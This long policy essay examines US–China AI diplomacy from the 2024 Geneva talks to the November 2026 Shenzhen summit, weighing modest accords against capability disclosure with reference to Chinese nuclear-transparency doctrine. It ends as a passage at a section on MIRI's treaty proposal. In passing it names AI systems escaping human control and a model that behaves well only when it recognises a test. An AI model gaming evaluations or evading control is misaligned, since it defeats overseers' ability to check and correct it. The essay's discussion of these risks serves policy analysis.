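# What US–China AI accords give up when they leave out capability disclosure

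## What the two governments have agreed on AI, and what they do not tell each other

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and Washington's lead on AI talks with Beijing, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for all artificial intelligence. His remarks appear in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

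The Shenzhen accord is the latest of a few AI accords between the United States and China. "Accord" here means any agreement between the two governments, binding or not, including joint statements and paired readouts, which are the separate accounts each government publishes of the same meeting. Most of their AI accords are paired readouts. The two governments are trying to manage dangers that neither can prevent alone, such as criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and a malfunction that one military mistakes for an attack by the other. Neither government has agreed in any of these accords to tell the other what its AI systems can do.

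The two governments have agreed to two types of commitment. An intent commitment is a statement of what a government will or will not do, for example that a person, never a program, will decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A practice commitment is an agreed way of behaving or communicating, for example calling the other capital when an AI system causes a serious accident. A modest accord contains only these two types. It leaves out capability disclosure, which means telling the other government what one's AI systems can do or what resources are used to build them. The US would be disclosing a capability if it told China that an American model could now give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

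Practice and disclosure overlap slightly. A government that reports an accident also reveals that its system was able to cause it, but only after the fact and about that one event.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials of the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following a summit between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping the previous November. They discussed AI risk and safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

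The Americans brought technical experts to the talks, while the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a "mismatch". The two sides also seem to have come for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks largely as another way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington approached them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

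In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with that statement. As of mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, remarks that it was odd that the two governments then went more than two years without an official dialogue on AI.

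Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the silence, though the two sides described the result very differently. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep hostile non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as reported in Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). He later ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic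 Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, rare earths and beef plants but not AI.

The talks began four months later, in New York on 20 September, as part of trade consultations between the two countries' economic teams, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the officials also discussed a communication channel for AI concerns.

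Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September and produced the fullest texts so far. There was still no signed agreement on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted as the visit closed that it had ended without a formal one, and what the two governments then published were two separate lists. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the AI passages side by side, and the Chinese list is available in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They nearly match. Both governments promise a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and both promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The differences are these:

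- The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
- In the American text the two countries "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese text they "agree on the establishment" of it.
- Washington expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing expected it "in November 2026".

The difference over the name goes beyond translation, because the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing's published text never uses the term.

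Two other items came out of the visit. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Chinese media that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The phrase appears in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) but not in the eight-point list. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It concerns military crises in general, and neither the list nor Wang's remark links it to AI.

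### Whether Beijing confirms the Shenzhen commitment

China's main public account of the meeting does not report any agreement on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its own website the same day, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own remark, and it expresses a wish about AI in general, with nothing on military decisions. The same account uses the word "agreed" for an action plan on the wider relationship, so house style is unlikely to explain why it reports no agreement on AI.

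This is easy to overstate. In May, Beijing announced an AI agreement that the White House fact sheet left out, but by September both governments had put the dialogue in writing. Xi's sentence is also compatible with what Bessent described. Still, for now the commitment on military AI rests on an American official's television interview.

The interview also leaves the scope of the commitment unclear. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". If a program picks targets one after another in a battle already under way, the first wording requires a human to take part in each choice. Under the last, a human's approval of the operation at the start may be enough. In Lima, Biden and Xi set a stricter standard, human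 control, for one specific decision. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving whatever the machine recommends. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The deadline for the dialogue's November round has passed on either government's wording, with no public confirmation that the officials met. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, as reported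 in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, on the eve of the summit, the governments had still announced no date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session.

The incident channel is further behind. In his speech, Bessent said the two sides "had agreed to establish" it. By 17 November neither government had named the people who would staff it, defined a reportable incident, or said what the side receiving an alert should do. In Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan wrote in late September that the meetings were settled but the alarm still existed only on paper. He recalled that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had himself described the hotline as a concept.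 Neither government has since announced that the channel is open.

Wang also raises the question of who decides what counts as an incident. According to American press reports he cites, the threshold is an event that could seriously threaten national security, such as an AI system running amok or an attack on critical infrastructure. But the September texts leave open whether each government decides for itself what is "serious" or the two decide together. Wang thinks Beijing is wary because it wants reciprocity, and he compares a line on which one side alone writes the definition to a rope for the other to pull. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly said she wanted the two countries to exchange reports of safety incidents, but that China would not accept being placed passively inside review frameworks that the United States defined on its own.

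As long as nobody settles the question, each government will presumably decide for itself whether to call. Wang cites a case from CNN that illustrates what that could mean. By this account, in the spring of 2026 intelligence analysts with US special operations forces used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapon parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were assembling to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. No one was harmed, and the error stayed inside one country's armed forces, but it nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship. Neither government has published anything from which an official could determine whether such an error warrants a call.

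### What disclosure could contain

The table below lists the agreed items by type. It also gives the source of the claim for any item that only one side has put on record.

| Meeting | Intent commitment | Practice commitment | Capability disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | | One round of talks on AI risk and safety | |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | | |
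| Beijing, May 2026 | | A dialogue between the governments on AI; a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent) | |
| Washington, September 2026 | Jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Wang Yi) | A standing AI dialogue; a channel for AI incidents | |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI (Bessent) | | |

The last column is empty. Critics allege that leaving out capability disclosure deprives the two countries of early warning of dangerous capabilities, a basis for verifying any stricter accord later, and political support inside the United States.

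One agenda item comes close to filling this gap. In his November speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be a practice commitment if Beijing confirms it, but the Chinese list from September contains nothing so specific. Each government would learn how the other examines its models, but not the results.

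A government could disclose a capability while revealing very little. The least revealing form of disclosure is a threshold notice, a short report that one of a state's systems has reached a level of dangerous ability that the two sides defined beforehand, with nothing about how it got there. The September channel would carry incident notices, which follow harm or a near miss, but a threshold notice can go out while the model is still in the laboratory and has hurt nobody.

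Test results reveal more, because a score shows how far a model is above or below the line, and scores across biology, hacking and other fields show where a rival is strong and where it lags. Scores are useful only if both sides know the test, which is one reason exchanging test methods would matter even though it discloses no capability by itself.

Next is the computing power a state uses to train and run its models. This measure of resources bears on every model the state could build in the coming year as well as the ones it already has. Disclosing it would be awkward for both governments at the moment. Washington restricts the chips China may buy, and tightened those limits again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said on his return that he thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. He could check that against an honest Chinese declaration of computing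 power, and Beijing could learn from an American one how large a lead it has to close.

Access to a model gives away the most. If Chinese specialists could put their own questions to an unreleased American system, they could check its abilities for themselves and might find some that its developer had missed. A copy of the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, would give them the model itself. Some companies already publish their parameters, so either government can download and test these open-weight models regardless of any agreement.

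## The case for an accord without capability disclosure

Chinese officials developed an answer to requests for disclosure about nuclear weapons long before anyone asked them about AI. The latest version is in a white paper from the State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The Chinese government holds that nuclear transparency should help build trust, take account of each country's security, and be voluntary, and that in present conditions "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It presents its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical transparency measure.

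### Why a weaker state hides its forces

China's position on nuclear transparency is more than thirty years old. Wu Riqiang, now a professor at Tsinghua University, traced its history in a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). In 1991 China told the UN Disarmament Commission that no state should lose security by becoming more open. Two years later a Chinese legislator, Peng Qingyuan, added that the countries with the largest and most sophisticated arsenals should go first. In 2009 Major General Qian Lihua of the defence ministry put openness about strategic intent above every other kind. He also said that transparency rests on mutual trust, which American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged. In Wu's ranking of what Beijing publishes, its intentions come first, then the history of its nuclear programme, then its present capabilities, and its future plans hardly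 appear.

Fan Jishe, then at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in *China's Nuclear Policy* (2013) that China kept quiet about its nuclear capability partly to protect its warheads. China had about 240 of them by the estimate he used and kept them on low alert, so an enemy that struck first might destroy them all. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control specialist, calls this method "quantitative ambiguity" in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*.

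Suppose a state has 20 long-range missiles and its rival has located all 20. If the total is public, the rival knows that a successful strike would leave nothing to retaliate with. If the total is secret, the rival cannot rule out another five, which could destroy five cities. A country with thousands of warheads can publish its total without losing anything. This is why, Wu reports, many Chinese scholars tell their American counterparts that exchanging numbers would do little harm to the United States and a great deal to China.

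The rest of the reasoning comes from China's concern about being behind. Li and Zhao describe a Chinese worry about "technical lagging", in which another country masters a military technology that China has not. Wu's later essay, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), adds a grievance about the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. When China signed it, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45, and the ban froze that difference. Chinese strategists concluded that the leading powers propose limits once they have what they need. Capability disclosure could also show the leading country exactly how far behind its rival is, which would help it pick the best moment to propose a freeze.

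Western scholars object that openness about intentions is the wrong kind. One scholar Wu quotes argues that armed forces take years to change, while intentions can change quickly and can be deceptive. Chinese scholars reply that a government learns little from capabilities alone, since Washington worries about North Korea's warheads and not about Britain's. The reply is correct about Britain, but it assumes a friendship that China and the United States lack. The underlying disagreement is over whether trust should come before openness, as Beijing wants, or be built through it, as Washington wants.

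Chinese specialists do not treat the doctrine as permanent. Li writes that as American detection improved, hiding the number of weapons stopped being enough, so China turned to mobile missiles and submarines. According to Wu's chapter, Li expected China to come to rely on hiding where its weapons are, and then to be able to say more about how many it has. Wu now goes further, arguing that a stronger China should put more weight on reassuring others. China's stockpile grew from an estimated 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025. Robert Rust of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, is less sure that openness would be good news. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), he suggests that if China gave up its secrecy, it might also be giving up its defensive posture.

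### How far the doctrine reaches AI

All of this concerns nuclear weapons, and the white paper does not extend it to AI. In the section on military AI, the government promises that weapons will stay under human control and that China will not join an AI arms race, and it calls for a mechanism to respond to risks. That section does not mention transparency, although the section on outer space has a paragraph on it.

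Chinese proposals for AI nonetheless look much like the nuclear doctrine. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University lists eight steps for the two countries. They include reaffirming human control of nuclear weapons, exploring a promise not to attack AI systems inside each other's nuclear command networks, and creating a crisis mechanism for emergencies with unmanned equipment. None of the eight requires either government to disclose what its AI can do. Jiang separately calls for more unclassified research on how militaries really use AI, which he thinks is necessary to define "meaningful human control", and this is the closest he comes to proposing disclosure. Tsinghua University's centre for security studies (CISS) would organise the official dialogue around shared risks, such as misuse by non-state actors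 and malfunctions.

The closest official parallel is a 2020 remark about missiles by Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry. He said that hostile American policies obliged China to keep some ambiguity about its arsenal, as Kinling Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. A Chinese official could make the same argument about AI today, citing chip controls instead of missile defence. Chinese state media have already accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*.

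Secrecy about nuclear warheads protects them from destruction, but knowing that a model is good at biology does not let anyone destroy it, and copies of it can be kept in many places. The other nuclear argument for secrecy, the fear of exposing a gap, applies to AI almost unchanged. If China honestly disclosed its computing power, Washington would learn which chip controls work.

There is also less to hide than with warheads, because almost all of China's models are open-weight, according to Brookings. Unreleased models, military systems and the computing power behind them remain secret. Peng's principle that the strongest should go first has an awkward result here too, because it would require Washington to disclose first while American companies lead in AI.

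### What Western advocates would agree on instead

American and European advocates of modest accords mostly have different reasons from Beijing's. They would like to know more about Chinese AI but think that insisting on disclosure would end the talks.

Ulrich Kühn of the University of Hamburg and Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the general argument in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (2024), before the present round of AI diplomacy. They start from the collapse of the old arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. China never belonged to that system and rejects verifiable limits on its nuclear forces, and partisan division makes it hard for any American president to conclude a formal treaty and keep it. They propose informal initiatives that address "the actions, rather than the capabilities, that can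 lead to escalation". For example, a government can refrain from a cyberattack on a rival's early-warning satellites without revealing how many missiles it has.

Their list for China and the United States includes pledges not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, advance notice of missile launches, talks on military doctrine, and human oversight of nuclear command where AI plays a part. It leaves out inspections, weapon counts and a treaty, although they do suggest limiting the production of nuclear material, which is a limit on capability.

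Advocates of behavioural arms control insist that pledges impose real constraints. Outsiders can check some of the pledges they propose. If China promises to give notice of long-range missile launches and then launches one without it, American sensors will detect the launch and American officials will know that no notice came. But a promise to keep a person involved in AI-assisted decisions can't be checked this way, because outsiders see only the resulting order. Behavioural arms control is therefore easier to defend for ships and missiles than for most of what governments do with AI.

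Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington, proposes an approach designed specifically for AI, which he calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each government would reduce the risks from its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other does. To help both do this better, officials and experts from the two countries would share information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Through this dialogue, each side would also learn how seriously the other takes these dangers.

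Sheehan treats binding promises as a bonus rather than an immediate aim. He also rejects exchanging chips for safety measures, and says Washington should walk away if that is all Beijing wants. He argues that making advanced AI safe is difficult and keeps changing, so a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. This is a strong argument against assuming that a tougher accord would automatically be safer. But his approach works only for dangers that each government already fears at home, and gives neither a reason to hold back when pressing on serves its own interest.

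In their Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea and propose a more detailed agenda. They would begin with cyberattacks, with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with failures that could harm critical infrastructure. Technical officials would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. Either side could contact the other about urgent events between meetings.

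MacCarthy and Schonander take the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their model. Each government already wanted humans to control nuclear launches, so the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that such a statement records what both sides would have done anyway. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants talks that would end in some constraints on both countries' AI, which they reject as disguised arms control. They also keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-weight developers off the agenda. Agreed red lines might come later, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

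They propose that each side share its "evaluations" of specific risks. If the term covers results as well as methods, this would be capability disclosure, which would go further than they intend.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, Godek and Elmgren call for a standing institution. Through it, the two governments would define AI risks and incidents, routinely share information about them, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think that precedent shows the two governments can keep a dialogue going when it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both.

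Elmgren and his colleague Clarissa Koh worked out the notification part in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The existing military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow for an AI system spreading through computer networks. They propose a faster channel run by civilian agencies, staffed with technical experts and used routinely so that it works in an emergency. It would be voluntary, and neither side would use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence.

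Godek and Elmgren define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is necessary. An unreleased model that can help build a biological weapon is not yet an incident under this definition. The routine exchanges in their proposal concern risks as well as incidents and could therefore cover such a model, but neither government would be obliged to mention it.

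### When checking a deal harms the side that opens up

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, makes the most general argument for leaving disclosure out. Two rivals could often save money by both building fewer weapons, yet they rarely agree to. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to monitoring. A state will sign only if it can check that its rival is keeping the deal, so the rival has to allow inspections. But what the inspectors learn may also help an attacker. If the least monitoring that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely allow, the two cannot make a deal even though both want one.

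"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) examines Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. In Iraq, inspections thorough enough to show that the banned weapons were gone would also have revealed a great deal about the regime's defences, at a time when Washington wanted Saddam Hussein out of power.

A modest accord avoids the problem because it does not require either side to disclose its capabilities. Its best defence against the criticism that it is too weak is that, on Coe and Vaynman's account, a stronger accord may be impossible to reach. For AI, the strength of this defence depends on how much a disclosure would help a rival copy the system or attack it, and forms of disclosure differ greatly in both respects. The assessments below are judgements rather than measurements.

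| What a state discloses | Use to a rival for copying | Use to a rival for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold notice | Evidence that the ability is achievable, but no method | A target for theft, if the notice names the laboratory |
| Test results | A guide to which research is paying off | A picture of where the state is weak |
| Test methods | Possible training material | Hints about dangers the testers have missed |
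| Total computing power | Almost none | Evidence of how well chip controls work |
| Locations of data centres | None | Targets for sabotage |
| Questions put to a private model | Answers from which to train an imitation | Practice at getting round its safeguards |
| Trained parameters | The whole model | Unlimited time to look for flaws |

The trade-off is severe for the items at the bottom of the table. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. A government that gave a rival such a model to check would also be giving it the model's dangerous capabilities. Data centre locations are less sensitive than they look, because large sites are hard to hide from satellites. A figure for total computing power helps nobody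 build a model, but for a country under chip controls it is sensitive in roughly the way a warhead count is for a country with a small arsenal.

Test methods, the item that advocates of modest accords most want to exchange, can also help a developer build the abilities they test for. To find out whether a model can help design a pathogen, a tester has to write down the difficult steps and what a correct answer looks like, and a developer could train a model on that material. Sheehan writes of a "fine line" between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to build it. His rule is to share techniques that add much more safety than capability. For example, one that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. If the details are too risky, the experts can discuss general approaches instead. The rule is sensible, but the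 numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate them for a real technique.

A threshold notice may well reveal less than a detailed test for the same ability. Coe and Vaynman's argument is therefore a good reason to keep model access out of an accord, a fair reason to leave out disclosure of full test scores and computing power, but a weak reason to leave out threshold notices. On nuclear weapons, Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* similarly recommends disclosure for specific purposes, enough to reduce worst-case assumptions without exposing operational detail.

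Advocates of modest accords can give other reasons for leaving the notice out. Elmgren and Koh want a channel that gives neither side an advantage. While American developers lead, Washington would usually have to send notice first, and Beijing would learn each time which ability had just become achievable. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These bargaining arguments could change with the balance between the two countries, while Coe and Vaynman's point about inspection would hold whoever was ahead.

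### What the two sides learn by talking

Advocates also argue that talks themselves give each side information, even without capability disclosure. Sheehan's case for this does not rely on trust. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a few hours of detailed discussion usually show whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. For example, an American engineer might ask how Chinese testers deal with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Someone who has run such tests will answer very differently from someone reading a prepared statement. Sheehan claims only that such discussions show how well the other side understands the danger, not what it will do, and he would combine them with a cold assessment of its interests.

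Others have reported similar gains. Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they went to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss the loss of human control over AI, and came back convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. Wu credits decades of nuclear dialogues, including many that mixed officials and academics, with training young Chinese specialists and helping both sides avoid worst-case assumptions. The Pentagon stopped funding the mixed dialogues in 2019 because official talks had made no progress, a decision Wu regrets.

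The best evidence that contact can reveal capabilities comes from the two countries' nuclear laboratories. In the 1980s and 1990s China let American visitors into almost all of its facilities for developing nuclear weapons, and into its test sites. According to Wu's chapter, the Americans learned a great deal, and the Chinese knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. Beijing opened up anyway because relations were good, which is how defenders of China's approach, trust before transparency, say it should work.

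The cooperation did not last. Li recalls that the United States withdrew an offer to receive Chinese scientists at its Nevada test site. Then in 1999 a congressional inquiry, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratories stopped their exchanges. Scientists on both sides later tried to revive them and failed. Because the exchanges had depended on goodwill, Washington could not keep learning from them once that goodwill was gone.

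The arguments advocates use to defend talks to Americans can also make China more guarded. Jeannette Chu, who once oversaw export control matters at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the AI dialogue in July as a way to "get visibility into where China is going". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that she went on to ask whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That may persuade a sceptic in Washington, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it a reason to send diplomats to the next meeting without engineers.

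The advocates admit much of this. Kühn and Williams see plenty of reasons for scepticism, including that China may not want bilateral arms control at all. They also ask who decides which behaviour counts as responsible, since informal rules tend to favour the powerful. Elmgren and Koh record that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Kimmel, who also wants the talks to go ahead, says earlier ones turned into "energetic airings of grievances".

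Sheehan concedes that his approach might well prove insufficient, depending on where the technology goes, and that the two governments would then need to adapt quickly. To do that, each would have to notice that the other's systems had become too dangerous for parallel efforts to be enough, and a modest accord gives neither an agreed way to find out.

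## The case against signing without disclosure

Critics of modest accords fall into two groups. Some think China would not currently keep any AI agreement worth having, and want Washington to concentrate on staying ahead. Others want an agreement with limits far stricter than any now under discussion, and think that promises nobody can check will not slow a race. Capability disclosure would partly satisfy those who want strict limits, but it would do little for those who expect China to cheat, because they would doubt the disclosures too.

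### McGuire's argument for "maximum pressure"

Before the May summit, Chris McGuire made the case for holding off in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and had earlier been the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

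McGuire grants that the two countries share some dangers, such as a terrorist using an AI model to build a biological weapon that could devastate both. But in his view Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States, whose lead he put at eight months. He points to smuggled American chips and to "distillation", training a model on the answers of a rival's better one. He therefore expects Chinese officials to treat AI safety talks as a way to get technology.

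He also doubts that China would keep an agreement if it signed one. Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control, which Chinese military strategists have called a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. China also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing of substance before that crisis, but in 1963, nine months after it, they agreed on a hotline and a ban on all but underground nuclear tests. McGuire concludes that China would probably break an AI agreement and that nobody could verify whether it had.

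So he wants to change Beijing's incentives before asking it to sign anything. He proposes "maximum pressure", which means closing the loopholes through which Chinese firms buy, rent or smuggle American computing power. He rejects both relaxing export controls in the hope of good faith and waiting for an AI disaster to frighten China into cooperating. He estimates that maximum pressure would extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a serious threat and want limits on it, even modest ones. They would keep their side of the bargain for fear that better American models would detect any cheating.

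McGuire does not oppose talking in the meantime, provided the talks cover only safety and leave out export controls. He expects them to build relationships but not to change Beijing's mind.

His argument relies on two claims about verification that are hard to reconcile. He says nobody could verify an agreement today, yet after a few years of pressure Beijing would comply because Washington could detect violations. This works only if a lead in AI brings a comparable lead in intelligence gathering. He asserts that it does, without explaining how a better model would reveal what a Chinese data centre is doing. Beijing would also have no equivalent way to check on Washington.

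The nuclear record gives his prediction mixed support. For decades the United States had the kind of lead over China in nuclear weapons that McGuire wants in AI. China signed the 1996 test ban while far behind, as he would expect, but it never accepted limits on its warheads, and it responded to the gap by hiding how many it had. If Beijing reacted the same way to a wider AI gap, maximum pressure would make capability disclosure less likely.

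McGuire thought the decision to use nuclear weapons was "likely a class of one", the only military use of AI that both governments would willingly restrict. If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is right, Xi has since agreed to something much broader. But the wording Bessent gave is so loose that it may not require either military to give anything up.

Other sceptics rely more on China's record. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) advised American officials to doubt that guardrails they cannot verify or enforce would constrain Beijing. He preferred no deal to one that trades lasting advantages for a diplomatic announcement. As evidence, he cited the trade promises made at the May summit. By July the sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart, and Chinese soybean purchases had only recently picked up. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues'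 *AI Safety* (2026), a set of forecasts from the Center for European Policy Analysis, Elly Rostoum recalled that the two countries had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other. If that deal ever had any force, she said, it was now "pretty much gone".

### What happened in Geneva

McGuire's main evidence about Chinese motives is the May 2024 dialogue. He says Washington sent leading technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gives much the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026).

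Chinese accounts partly confirm this. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN that the Chinese government reposted, called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive" but also recorded China's "solemn position" against American restrictions on its AI. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published by China-US Focus, reports that the Chinese side proposed joint research projects. These would have given Chinese scientists some access to American know-how, which fits McGuire's view of what Beijing wanted.

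His description of the Chinese team as diplomats is too simple, since four of the six Chinese bodies present dealt with science, industry, economic planning and the internet. But a list of ministries does not show whether anyone in the room could discuss how to test a model. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the delegation, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs pointed out that the ministry's arms control department, which handles global negotiations on AI, did not lead.

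McGuire also leaves out what the Americans brought to the talks. According to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the United States "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Geopolitechs took this to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The American team included officials from the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls. That same month, according to a Reuters report quoted in Global Times, the Biden administration was making preliminary plans to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI models. A Chinese official could reasonably have thought that the talks were partly about export controls.

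Nobody proposed a deal in Geneva for China to turn down. American officials told reporters beforehand that they expected no concrete agreement, and RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) noted that the talks did not aim at any substantive outcome. Geneva is good evidence that Beijing wanted to talk about chips, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse to agree on anything else. Six months later, in Lima, Xi affirmed human control of nuclear weapons.

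The meeting also took place two and a half years ago. Singer thinks China has since begun to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has developed its own tests for these risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. But Singer agrees with McGuire that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety promises.

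### Why promises may not slow a race

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants the two governments to agree on far more. Its researchers believe that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like present methods. In late 2025 they published a draft treaty meant to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

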